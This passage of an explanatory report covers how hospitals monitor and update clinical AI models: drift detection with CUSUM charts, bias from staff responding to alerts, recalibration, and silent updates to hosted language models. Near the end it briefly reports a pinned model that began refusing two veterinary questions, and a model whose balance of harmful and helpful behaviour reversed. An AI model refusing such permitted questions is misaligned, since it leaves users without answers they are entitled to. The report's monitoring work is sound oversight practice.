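These figures vary a lot by chance. Suppose a hospital scores 400 patients a month and 8% of them, or 32, deteriorate. If the true AUROC is 0.80, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.71 to 0.89 for one month's result. System A in Kopanitsa's study lost 0.04 over the whole follow-up, a drop too small to detect in a single month at this hospital. Collecting the 200 cases suggested for a precise calibration curve would take more than six months. Testing more often creates more false alarms. If the hospital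 ran a separate test at the 5% level every month, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year without any drift.

Dolin and colleagues propose to handle these problems by treating monitoring as formal hypothesis testing, with error rates that the institution chooses beforehand. They separate two questions that people often confuse, whether the data have changed and whether the model has become worse. For the latter, let M₀ be the model's performance before deployment, M₁ its performance now, and τ the largest drop that the hospital will tolerate:

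- H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ
- H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

The hospital raises an alarm if the data reject H₀. Without the margin τ, a large hospital could raise an alarm over a trivial decline simply because it has enough patients to detect one. Doctors have to set τ, because the acceptable number of missed patients can't be determined statistically. A second version of the test ignores earlier performance and checks whether the model has fallen below a fixed minimum.

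When the test raises no alarm, it has only failed to reject H₀. This doesn't demonstrate sustained performance, although Dolin and colleagues describe the test as useful for that purpose. With 32 deteriorations a month, the test will usually fail to reject H₀ even if the model has become considerably worse. A hospital that wants positive evidence would have to reverse the hypotheses, as researchers do in non-inferiority trials, and assume that the drop in performance is too large until the data rule that out. This would take far more patients, but a small hospital would see how little it knows about the model's current performance.

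Averages also hide poor performance in particular groups of patients. Dolin and colleagues regard finding these groups as an open problem, along with the shortage of labels. Possible substitutes for labels include billing codes, laboratory results, and readmission within 30 days instead of 90. These are available sooner, but their relation to the real outcome can also drift. Another option is to have experts label only the most informative patients.

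### Control charts and the problem of small numbers

Factories have long used control charts to separate a real change from ordinary variation, and hospitals can use them too. The analyst plots a measurement every month and draws limits around its normal level, usually three standard deviations away. A point outside these limits is an alarm.

At the hospital with 400 patients a month and an outcome rate of 8%, the standard deviation of the monthly rate is √(0.08 × 0.92 / 400), or 1.36 percentage points. The upper limit is therefore 8% + 3 × 1.36%, or about 12.1%, so a month needs at least 49 cases to exceed it. If the true rate rises to 10% while the model still predicts 8%, the hospital should expect 40 cases a month, well below the limit. The table compares this hospital with one ten times its size.

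| | 400 patients a month | 4,000 patients a month |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cases at 8% | 32 | 320 |
| Cases needed for an alarm | 49 | 372 |
| Expected cases at 10% | 40 | 400 |
| Chance of an alarm each month | about 8% | about 93% |
| Average time to an alarm | about a year | about a month |

The small hospital has the same model, drift and chart as the large one, but it has about a one in eight chance of still having had no alarm after two years. By then, about 190 more patients will have deteriorated than the model predicted. The large hospital has the same difficulty detecting drift in any group that makes up a tenth of its patients.

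With narrower limits, set at two standard deviations, the small hospital would detect the rise after about three months on average. It would also get a false alarm for a high rate about once every two and a half years, compared with once in about 40 years with the wider limits. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a single measure. But a hospital that watched 20 independent measures this way would have a false alarm roughly every seven weeks, and its staff might stop investigating.

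A better approach is to let small excesses add up. A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) keeps a running total, S. Each month the analyst adds the number of cases and subtracts 36, which is halfway between the 32 cases expected at 8% and the 40 expected at 10%. The total never goes below zero:

S this month = max(0, S last month + cases − 36)

If exactly 40 patients deteriorate every month, S rises to 4, 8, 12, 16 and then 20. With the alarm threshold set at 19, the hospital would notice in the fifth month. Real counts vary, but the average delay is still about five months, and false alarms are about as rare as with the three-sigma chart.

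The CUSUM works best for changes of the size the analyst designed it to detect. It also needs an accurate baseline. A hospital that estimated its 8% rate from one year of 4,800 patients would know the true rate only to within about 0.8 percentage points either way, and if the rate had really been 8.8% all along, the chart would give false alarms much more often. Both charts can mislead if they track only the outcome rate, because a rise in outcomes doesn't indicate an error if the system's predictions rise with it. Plotting observed minus predicted cases avoids this problem, and the arithmetic is nearly the same.

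A small hospital can use a CUSUM or review longer periods, and it can pool its results with other hospitals that use the same product. Pooling would reveal a general decline in the model but could hide a local fault, such as one caused by a hospital's new nursing form. Telemetry therefore matters even more for a small hospital. If missing blood results rise from 5% to 20% of 400 patients, the count goes from 20 to 80, and a three-sigma chart is almost certain to alarm in the first month.

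### Why a working model can look wrong

Collecting data on more patients won't remove the bias that arises when staff prevent the outcomes a model predicts. This bias distorts both calibration and the measures that hospitals use to judge alerts. Suppose the hospital's system flags 40 of the 400 patients. Without extra care, 16 of those 40 would deteriorate, and so would 16 of the other 360. The response team visits the flagged patients and prevents half of their deteriorations, so the records show 8 cases among them instead of 16.

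The positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who deteriorate, has fallen from 40% to 20%. The share of all deteriorations that the system flagged has fallen from 50% (16 of 32) to 33% (8 of 24). Both declines would usually count as evidence of a failing model, although the system has helped to protect eight patients. If the team later stopped answering its pages, both figures would recover even though the alerts no longer helped any patients.

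Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, show that the bias can also go the other way. In their example of a model that predicts unplanned readmissions, the positive predictive value looks too low and the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who stay well, looks too high, because patients who receive no extra care are disproportionately at low risk. A hospital could therefore worry needlessly about the model's warnings while being too confident about the patients the model didn't flag.

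The most direct remedy is a hold-out set, a random group of patients who receive standard care whatever the model predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes how their outcomes give unbiased data, but also notes that hold-out sets are difficult to use for models of readmission and mortality. If the alerts work, withholding them from some patients is an ethical problem. Data collection would also be slow at the small hospital, where holding out a tenth of patients would give 40 a month, with about three deteriorations among them. Collecting 200 deteriorations would take more than five years.

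An easier option is to monitor only the patients staff chose not to treat. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) gives two conditions, either of which is enough to make this valid. The first is that treatment depends only on the score and on other recorded facts that the analyst takes into account. The second allows staff to use unrecorded information, such as how ill a patient looks, as long as the resulting bias stays constant over time. A CUSUM on the untreated patients can then detect a change in calibration. The paper's version recalculates its limits as patients and treatment habits change, and doesn't assume that the hospital knew the model's initial performance exactly.

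In a test on records of a risk calculator for nausea and vomiting after surgery, the method raised an alarm about the unchanged calculator during the pandemic, while a repeatedly retrained version stayed well calibrated. The method's main weakness is that doctors may trust the calculator enough to treat nearly everyone with a high score. Hardly any untreated high-risk patients then remain, and the hospital may be slow to notice that high scores have become wrong. Analysts can instead give more weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones, but they need to know how likely each patient was to receive treatment, and that changes as staff gain or lose confidence in the system.

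Each of these remedies rests on assumptions that a small hospital would struggle to check. At a minimum, the hospital should record whether staff responded to each alert. If the positive predictive value then falls, an analyst can at least see whether staff responses changed at the same time.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Institutions sometimes never get the outcome data they need to check a model's predictions. The Mayo team planned a separate data feed to record whether patients received palliative care, but other work took priority and nobody built it. The team monitored the distribution of the model's scores instead. Faust and colleagues report that the average score rose by 0.005% a day, which they call statistically significant but functionally small. If they mean percentage points, the rise adds up to about 3.7 points over two years, which may matter for a model whose scores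 are mostly near zero. Without outcome data, nobody can tell whether the patients had become sicker or the model had drifted.

A hospital can estimate a model's accuracy from its scores alone, but the estimate is reliable only while the model is well calibrated, and loss of calibration is what the hospital wants to detect. If the real risk of flagged patients falls from 30% to 15% but their scores stay the same, the estimate doesn't change either.

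Black Box Shift Estimation, which Dolin and colleagues mention as a way to estimate a change in the outcome rate, uses the model's known error rates. Suppose that at launch the system flagged 75% of patients who deteriorated and 10% of those who didn't. With an outcome rate of 8%, it flagged 0.08 × 75% + 0.92 × 10%, or 15.2% of all patients. If it now flags 16.5%, and its error rates are unchanged, the outcome rate p must satisfy

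0.75p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.165

so p = 10%. The analyst has found the rise without a single new label. Unfortunately, with 400 patients a month, the flagged share varies by about 1.8 points by chance alone, which is more than the 1.3-point change. The method also assumes that sick patients look the same as before. After the change of nursing form, more patients would trigger the alert, and the calculation would wrongly attribute this to more illness.

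An institution can also compare a model's outputs with those of other models. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Ensemble Monitoring Model for commercial products that detect bleeding in the brain on CT scans. Hospitals can't see inside these products, so the monitor runs five separate models, trained for the same task, on each scan. The share that agree with the product indicates how much confidence a radiologist should have in its answer.

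In a test on 2,919 scans, five models were used to monitor a commercial product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. The product was right in 1,479 of the 1,617 cases (91%) where all five models agreed with it, but in only 65% of the cases where at least one disagreed. Agreement doesn't rule out an error, because models that learn the same task tend to have difficulty with the same cases. All five models agreed with the product on 138 of its 592 errors, mostly because the bleeding was very subtle or something else on the scan looked like blood.

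The value of the warnings also depends on how common bleeding is. Where 5% of scans show it, warnings about the product's positive findings could improve relative accuracy by 38%, with false alarms in 0.14% of cases. Warnings about its negative findings could improve it by only 0.41%, with false alarms in 1.4% of cases. These gains assume that radiologists correct the errors after a warning, so they are closer to an upper limit than a measured benefit for patients.

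The monitor runs without labels, but training it requires many. The full training set had 18,370 scans, and performance began to level off at about 10,000. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, acknowledge that this requirement may prevent institutions with few resources from using the monitor, and argue that vendors should share responsibility for monitoring. They also found that its performance varied with patients' gender, age and race. Falling agreement over several weeks might indicate drift, but this use has only been proposed. A new scanner could also degrade the product and its five monitors at the same time.

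### Generative systems and agents

A system that writes text has no single score to compare with an outcome. IHI, a nonprofit that works on healthcare quality, says that monitoring methods for generative AI are still being developed and that, before deploying a tool, teams should define how they will monitor it. The main methods in use are fixed test sets, model-based graders, human review of sampled outputs, and user feedback.

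*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines most of these. The agent, Hyperscribe, listens to a consultation and turns it into structured entries in the patient's record. Several of the researchers work for Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, so they were evaluating their own product.

Their fixed test set has 823 cases, most of them from real visits. For each case, two clinicians independently listed the criteria a good note should meet. Language models then scored about 57,000 notes from seven versions of the agent against such lists. The median score was 83% to 84% for the first four versions and 94% to 95% for the last three. The jump coincided with newer underlying models from outside suppliers, while the company's own changes to prompts and data formats had made little difference.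 A supplier's update could presumably cause an equally large fall, and the test set would reveal it before patients were affected. The standard deviation was about 28 points even for the later versions, so some notes must still have scored very badly despite the high median.

A fixed test set uses the same cases each time, so a change in the score has to come from the system or the grader. It is therefore good at detecting a supplier's update but can't detect a change in the hospital's patients or work. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) warns that a test set can also lose its value if its questions end up in a later model's training data.

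Model-based graders are language models that score another system's output against written criteria. They can score every note, but when errors are rare, most of the notes they flag may be fine. Suppose 2% of notes contain a serious error, and a grader catches 80% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of good notes. It flags 6.5% of all notes, and about three quarters of those flags are false. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work for Google, recommend using a grader from a different model family than the system it grades and checking the grader against human judgement. The institution should also keep the grader's version fixed or re-test it after an update, because a change in the grader can look like drift in the system.

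Human review of a random sample of notes can catch errors that no one wrote a criterion for. Clinicians in the Hyperscribe study found treatment plans especially hard to capture in criteria. But if 2% of notes contain a serious error, a reviewer who reads 50 random notes has a 36% chance of finding none. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, staff would have to read about 300 random notes and find no serious errors. It makes sense to review extra notes from risky situations, such as medication changes, but the hospital has to analyse these separately because they aren't representative.

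User feedback is the easiest evidence of drift to collect, and it can be very specific. One clinician reported that Hyperscribe had recorded a patient's account of her father's psychiatric problems as her own, and the company then changed the instructions for recognising speakers. Over about three months, the share of feedback entries that reported errors fell from 79% to 30%. Shah and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the fixes worked, which is plausible. But there were only 107 entries, and the share that report errors doesn't measure how often the system makes them. It would also fall if frustrated users stopped reporting problems. Feedback also misses any omissions that users don't notice.

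Telemetry is still useful for agents if it tracks more than whether they finish tasks. In the experiments, 6.6% of Hyperscribe's attempts to write a note met at least one error, but automatic retries resolved most of these, so 99.6% of attempts were eventually completed. A hospital that tracked only completion would miss a doubling of the errors, because completion would still be about 99%. A completed note can also be incorrect. Hyperscribe can act only through a limited set of structured commands, and its logs let staff trace a failure to the step where it arose. This is much harder with an agent that can take any action.

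### From a signal to a decision

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, December 2025, revised January 2026) presents the framework that Stanford Health Care uses to monitor both traditional and generative AI. The framework has three parts: system integrity (whether the system runs without errors), performance (whether it stays accurate as care changes) and impact (whether it still benefits clinicians and patients). For each part, a monitoring plan specifies what to measure and when to review it. An alarm is of little use if nobody has to respond to it, so the plan also specifies who must act and what that person should do.

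For the hypothetical hospital's deterioration score, such a plan might look like this:

| | Metric | Review | Responsible | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Share of blood results missing | Daily | IT analyst on duty | Above 10%, warn the wards and repair the feed |
| Performance | CUSUM of observed minus predicted cases | Monthly | Data analyst | At the alarm limit, look for a data fault, then consider recalibration |
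| Impact | Share of pages that lead to a change in care | Every three months | Head of the response team | Below one in ten, change the threshold or consider retirement |

The third row matters because a model can be accurate and still useless, for example if nurses already know about every patient it flags. The fourth column can be the hardest to fill in. Keyes and colleagues list obstacles to their framework, including conflicting priorities within complex organisations and the effort and cost for health systems with limited resources.

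Practical limits also affect which metrics get into a plan. *IMPACC Monitoring* describes a panel at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) that rated possible measures and kept those that scored at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility. This avoids plans that nobody can carry out, but an essential measure can be dropped because it is hard to collect, as happened with the outcome data at Mayo. An institution that leaves out a measure for this reason should record which failures it will be unable to detect.

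The Mayo team also had to agree on what counted as an alarm. One person might dismiss a 5% shift in an input while a colleague wanted immediate action, so team members emailed each other about every shift they noticed and decided together. They summarised the result for clinicians in four colours. Blue meant normal operation, and green meant a minor change in layout. Yellow meant that the scores might be a day old and staff should be cautious, and red meant that staff should not use the tool until the team had fixed it.

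There is little evidence on which of these arrangements detects problems soonest. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a scoping review, describes the evidence on specific methods as sparse and heterogeneous. Still, the Mayo team's approach was sensible: after an alarm, they checked the data feed for faults before considering whether to retrain the model. Restoring the missing troponin results required only a link to the new laboratory code, and retraining on the faulty data would have built the gap into the next version.

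## When should a model be updated, and how can an update go wrong?

After an alarm, a hospital can make repairs ranging from restoring a missing input to buying another model. Larger repairs can correct more kinds of error, but they need more data and change more of a system that staff have learned to work with, so it makes sense to start with the smallest and go further only if that isn't enough.

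| Update | What it changes | What it can't correct | Values to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the data feed | Only the inputs | A real change in patients or care | None |
| Adjust the intercept | Moves all risks up or down together | Predictions that are too extreme, poor ranking | 1 |
| Adjust intercept and slope | Also pulls the risks together or apart | Poor ranking | 2 |
| Re-estimate the model | The weight of every input | Gaps in what the model receives | In a regression, one per input plus the intercept |
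| Replace the model | The inputs, the method or both | Faulty data | Depends on the new model |

### The two recalibration steps

The line that analysts use to measure calibration can also correct it. The smaller step adjusts only the intercept:

logit(new risk) = α + logit(old risk)

The larger one adjusts the slope as well:

logit(new risk) = α + β × logit(old risk)

The analyst finds α and β by fitting a logistic regression to data from recent patients, with the log-odds of the old predictions as the only predictor. For the smaller step, the analyst fixes β at 1 and estimates only α. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence* describes the procedure for stroke patients.

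Suppose the hypothetical hospital's deterioration score put 1,000 recent patients at three levels of risk:

| Old score | Patients | Deteriorated | Intercept adjusted (α = −0.21) | Both adjusted (α = −0.5, β = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 700 | 38 (5.4%) | 4.1% | 5.4% |
| 20% | 200 | 33 (16.5%) | 16.9% | 16.7% |
| 60% | 100 | 46 (46%) | 54.9% | 45.6% |

The old scores predicted 135 deteriorations (35 + 40 + 60), but only 117 occurred. Adjusting the intercept alone corrects the total, but it lowers the 5% scores, which were nearly right, and leaves the highest scores too high. Adjusting the slope as well corrects all three levels. For a patient with an old score of 60%, the new log-odds are −0.5 + 0.8 × 0.405 = −0.176, which is a risk of 45.6%.

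Both steps change which patients get a visit, even though they leave the ranking of patients the same. The middle group's score falls from 20% to about 17%, below the threshold for paging the response team, so the team would stop visiting 200 patients, 33 of whom deteriorated. Doctors therefore have to reconsider the threshold whenever an analyst recalibrates the score.

Re-estimation can make corrections that recalibration can't. *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* gives a fertility model's coefficients before and after each kind of update. Recalibrating the slope multiplied them all by about 0.75, so the coefficient for ICSI, a technique in which staff inject a single sperm into the egg, went from 0.216 to 0.161. Re-estimating every coefficient from the new data brought it to −0.006. Re-estimation also changed the sign of the coefficient for male infertility,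 from −0.101 to 0.051, which multiplying all the coefficients by the same positive number could not have done.

### How much data each step needs

Estimating one or two numbers takes far less data than estimating a whole model, but still more than a small hospital collects in a month. With 32 deteriorations, the hypothetical hospital could estimate α only to within about 0.4 either way, which is twice the correction in the example. Even with all 117 cases, the true slope could lie between about 0.65 and 0.95.

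Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, measured the effect of re-estimating a model on too little data. The model they studied predicts the risk of death within a year of a lung transplant, and the United States uses it to help allocate donor lungs. They built it from transplants in 2007–2009, then simulated quarterly updates over 2010–2015, using different methods. An average quarter had 456 patients and 60 deaths. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, so lower is better.

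| Update every quarter | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Intercept | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| All 15 values re-estimated | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |

The re-estimated model's predictions were far too extreme, and it ranked patients worse than the model that was never updated. It did much better when each update used the latest eight quarters, which included about 480 deaths. Its slope rose to 0.76, and its Brier score matched that of recalibration. A planned study of diabetic eye disease, *Diabetic retinopathy progression in patients under monitoring for treatment or vision loss*, calculates that updating a model with 19 candidate predictors requires at least 1,810 patients and 293 outcome events. The hypothetical hospital would need nine months to collect that many events.

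Schnellinger and colleagues also found that more frequent recalibration worked slightly better. But their replay updated the model for each quarter using one-year outcomes from the quarter before, most of which a real transplant programme would not yet have had. The advantage of quarterly updates would probably be smaller in practice.

### Choosing the smallest sufficient update

An analyst can use a statistical test to decide how far to go. Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017), in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, set out a closed testing procedure, which limits the overall chance of an unnecessary update. It starts by fitting every candidate to the new data, and then works through these comparisons:

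1. Compare the re-estimated model with the original. If it doesn't fit significantly better, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare it with the version that has a new intercept. If it doesn't fit significantly better, adjust only the intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare it with the version that has a new intercept and slope. If it doesn't fit significantly better, adjust those two. If it does, use the re-estimated model.

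Each comparison uses a likelihood ratio test to check whether the improvement in fit is larger than the extra estimated values would produce by chance. For a model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome and has 14 coefficients and an intercept, the three tests allow for 15, 14 and 13 extra values.

The procedure doesn't protect an institution that has too little data. In the lung transplant study, it recommended an update in only 12 of 24 quarters, but five of those updates were full re-estimations, and the calibration slope ended at 0.12. When each decision used two quarters of data, the slope was 0.75. A hospital should set a minimum number of outcome events for re-estimation before it runs the test, and allow only recalibration below that number.

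Updates can follow a schedule or a trigger. Developers update QRISK, the cardiovascular score, every year, according to *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* suggests updating on a trigger, such as when a measure of how well the model ranks patients by risk worsens by more than 5%. At a small hospital, noise would often set off that trigger, and calibration usually worsens before ranking does, so the observed-minus-predicted CUSUM is a better choice.

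### Updates triggered without outcome labels

Outcome-based triggers are slow when outcomes arrive late. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested a trigger that doesn't need outcomes. They used the records of 143,049 patients on general medicine wards at seven Toronto hospitals from January 2010 to August 2020. Their model, a neural network with 91 inputs such as laboratory tests and transfusions, estimated every 24 hours whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They trained the model on data up to 2018, then ran it on the 2019 and 2020 records as if it were in use.

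The method for finding shifts compared the distribution of a model's outputs, rather than its 91 inputs, in new data with the distribution in a reference period or hospital. It detected differences between academic and community hospitals and among patients admitted from nursing homes. It also detected changes at one hospital in the number of tests for BNP, a marker of heart failure, and D-dimer, a marker of blood clots. It found no shift when two hospitals adopted a more sensitive troponin test. It also found none over the pandemic period as a whole, but a rolling 14-day window showed a shift in April 2020, during the first lockdown.

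Outcome data confirmed that some of these shifts were harmful. After the changes in BNP and D-dimer testing, the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. Retraining when the detector found a shift worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. The best settings were an interval of 120 days, training data from the previous 60 days and a detection test on 1,000 hospital stays.

The size of the benefit is unclear. The paper reports an AUROC gain of 0.44 over the unchanged model during the pandemic. Since an AUROC can't exceed 1, the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, close to chance, yet the paper also reports AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for various groups of diagnoses. The 0.44 figure is probably a misprint, as the paper's other training strategies gained about 0.04 or 0.05. Subasri and colleagues also seem to have chosen their settings on the same months in which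 they measured the gain, which would make any gain look larger.

The method also reduces waiting less than it first appears to. Detection works without labels, but retraining needs them. The Toronto model could learn from the past 60 days only because its outcome is known after two weeks. The hypothetical hospital, with 400 patients a month, would need two and a half months to collect 1,000 patients for one detection test. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* points out that automation also adds maintenance, because a self-updating model depends on data pipelines and retraining scripts that need upkeep.

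### Learning from outcomes the model changed

As in the earlier example, recalibrating on outcomes that the response team has improved can lower patients' scores until the visits stop. If the hospital recalibrated automatically, the scores could then swing back and forth. Without the visits, more patients would deteriorate, so the next recalibration would raise the scores and the visits would resume. The recalibration after that would lower the scores again. In every second period, patients who needed a visit would not get one.

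If observed risk falls among flagged patients, an analyst should therefore check what staff did for them before adjusting the score. Recalibrating on untreated patients avoids the problem under the same conditions that make it safe to monitor only those patients. If the hospital has no record of who received a visit, it may be safer not to change the score.

### New errors in familiar cases

A more accurate version can still be wrong where the old one was right. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) discusses research on such "negative flips" in language models. Suppose the old version handles 900 of 1,000 cases correctly and the new one 930. The new version may have fixed 60 errors and introduced 30. Staff who know the old version's weaknesses check its output in those cases and trust it elsewhere, so they may miss the 30 new errors.

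Guan and colleagues describe a more severe form, catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data erases something the model learned earlier. Rare conditions and small groups of patients are most at risk, because a few months of recent records may contain very few examples of them. The Toronto model showed this problem when its retraining ran for too long. Developers can reduce it by mixing older cases into the new training data or by keeping parts of the model fixed. The deployer can look for it by running the old and new versions on the same cases and reading those where they disagree. Comparing average accuracy would not reveal these disagreements.

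### Better on average, worse for a group

A single correction for all patients mostly fits the largest group. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 10% risk for each of 900 men and 100 women. Care for the men then improves and their risk falls to 7%, while the women's stays at 10%. The hospital now observes 73 cases instead of 100, so it lowers everyone's predicted risk to 7.3%. The average prediction is right again, but the prediction for women, which was correct before the update, is now too low.

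Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, looked for such effects in 1,739,666 operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained three random forest models on cases from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, and tracked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. One copy of each model stayed unchanged. Software monitored the other copy's calibration across all patients and, when it worsened, either kept the model as it was or recalibrated it in one of three ways. Over ten years it recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times, which is much less work than recalibrating every quarter.

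Recalibration kept the predicted risks close to the observed ones in the population as a whole. It restored classification accuracy only for readmission, and there it reduced sensitivity, the share of readmissions the model caught, to below its level at the start. The differences between groups (fairness gaps) followed no single pattern:

| Gap | Without updating | With updating |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, accuracy, Black and White patients | Grew | Both groups improved, but the gap remained |
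| Readmission, accuracy, women and men | Grew | Returned to near its initial size |
| Mortality, accuracy, women and men | Grew | Grew less |
| Pneumonia, accuracy, women and men | Grew | No effect |
| Pneumonia, calibration, women and men | Shrank | Stayed stable, and so was larger in later years |

Davis and colleagues call this drift in fairness, and treat the last row as a case where updating widened a gap. But without updating, the gap shrank only because predictions got worse for men while those for women stayed the same. Updating improved calibration for both groups, especially men, who had about ten times as many operations as women. A hospital that kept the unchanged model for its smaller gap would give men worse predictions without helping women. It therefore needs to check each group's accuracy as well as the gap between groups.

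The study is exploratory. It tested many measures without fully correcting for multiple comparisons, and its results for women were imprecise because it included fewer of them. It is still good evidence that an analyst can't infer the effect on a group from the average effect. A small hospital would have to pool data with other hospitals to check how an update affects a small group.

### Updates the deployer doesn't control

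An institution that uses a hosted language model sends each request to the provider's servers, and the provider decides what software answers it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects users without corresponding public disclosure. The provider may have changed the model itself or the system around it, such as the hidden instructions, the safety filter or the rules that route requests to different models.

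The main defence is version pinning, which means requesting one fixed snapshot by name. The alternative is an alias, a general name that the provider can point to newer versions. The alias "deepseek-chat", for instance, has pointed to several versions since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine providers they examined offered dated or otherwise versioned model names, but only five documented a snapshot that customers could pin, and only two published a central list of which snapshot each alias stood for. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one used in the published safety tests.

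Behaviour can change a great deal under an alias, a model name that the provider can point to updated versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT-5 under an alias on two dates, two months apart. By the second date, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Pinning reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tracked a pinned Claude model whose weights and configuration Anthropic promises not to change. Between June and August, the model began to refuse two questions about veterinary cases. At the low reasoning setting, the share of runs in which it reasoned before answering fell from 59% to zero. Accidents can also change a pinned model's behaviour. Chishti and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of three faults in August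 2025, including one that misrouted 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at its worst.

A larger survey suggests that detectable changes are fairly common at some providers and rare at others. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to the possible first pieces of its answer. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so they compared averages from successive 24-hour periods. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per model per year of observation, and none among OpenAI's 19 models.

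Nobody confirmed the changes, and two of the providers contacted declined to give details, though one of the two said it made changes regularly. The method can't distinguish new hardware from a new model, so some of the 37 changes may have made no difference to users. Most of the changes involved models whose weights anyone can download. An institution can keep such a model stable only by running a fixed copy itself, which means maintaining the servers too.

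A well-known older example shows how much an upgrade can break. Between March and June 2023, the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Chishti and colleagues describe this as a change without a new version, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the original researchers had compared two explicitly different versions. The example is therefore weaker than people often assume, because it doesn't show that a fixed version drifted.

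### Testing a new version before accepting it

Chishti and colleagues propose that the deployer treat a new model version like any other software component and refuse it until it passes local tests. The deployer first writes down what the system must do, with a measurable limit for each requirement. It then groups its test cases by the kind of harm an error would cause and sets a pass mark for each group, so that a gain in one can't hide a loss in another. For a tool that drafts clinical notes, the pass marks might allow no errors in medication doses but a few in layout.

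In one study, researchers tested seven Claude models on 25 programming tasks, running each task three to five times. Database and login functions stayed mostly stable across versions, but structured output was less stable. One model wrote JavaScript where the task required Python, and others returned empty files. One function passed every test with Sonnet 4 and failed one of them the next day. The researchers suspect an unannounced change, but ordinary variation could also explain it, because identical requests sometimes passed and sometimes failed.

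A test therefore has to measure this variation before it can detect a change. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) used two pinned versions of Claude Sonnet to judge other models' answers. When each version judged the same items again, one changed its verdict on about 5% of them and the other on about 15%. A hospital with 200 test cases should run the old version at least twice. If those two runs disagree on 10 cases, and the new version disagrees with the old on 12, there is little sign of a real change. If the new version disagrees with the old on 40, staff should read those cases.

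Changes in the rate of rare errors are much harder to detect. If the rate of serious errors doubled from 2% to 4%, a set of 200 cases would contain four errors on average before the update and eight after it, a difference that chance can easily produce. A small test set can rule out a gross failure but not a moderate increase in rare errors, so staff still need to review more notes than usual in the first weeks after an update.

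An institution can do all this only if it learns of the update in time and can still use the old version while it tests the new one. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) found that providers' notice periods for changes and retirements ranged from zero to six months. In both cases that Facchini could check, the provider had not kept to its own notice period. In September 2025, Facchini had four models decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. A year later, the providers had withdrawn three of them. The one that still answered under its old name favoured founders from elite universities about four fifths as much as before. The replacements favoured them too, to different degrees, so an audit of the old models remained a fair guide to the direction of the bias but not to its size.

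The same conditions apply to the vendor of a clinical score. Before buying, a hospital can ask for a notice period longer than its own acceptance test, a period when both versions run, and the right to refuse or postpone a version. Some regulators approve a plan of changes in advance, which gives the hospital an early list of the changes to expect. The contract should also allow the hospital to run tests, since Abraham and Bucknall found clauses in six of nine providers' terms that could discourage outside evaluation.

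While both versions run, the hospital can score the same patients with each and show staff only the old version's results. It has to compare the two versions without its local recalibration, then estimate α and β again for the new one. That would have prevented the double correction in the hypothetical hospital.

If a provider changes a model without notice, the institution can only find out afterwards. Running a few test cases daily would catch a large change within a day. Hourly checks with Chauvin and colleagues' method cost about 14 cents a year per model at the prices they used, but the method needs probabilities that only 23% of the hosted models they could reach returned. Either way, staff will already have used the changed system for some hours, and the institution needs a way to stop the system.

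## What must an institution be able to do when a system fails?

An institution that finds a fault in a running system has to protect the people the fault would affect next and find those it has already affected. On the night the hypothetical hospital's score failed to trigger a page, every other patient on the ward also had a halved score. Scores had been halved for every patient since the vendor's update, and some of those patients may have been harmed without anyone connecting the harm to the score.

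Incident response is the work between the first sign of a fault and the last repair. Each of its eight steps relies on a record or an authority that the hospital can't create during the emergency. For example, staff can't look up a score that the software didn't store, and a nurse can't get a committee's permission in the middle of the night.

| Step | What the hospital does | What it must already have |
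|---|---|---|
| Notice | A doctor reports that a very sick patient triggered no page | A log of scores and pages, and one place to report problems |
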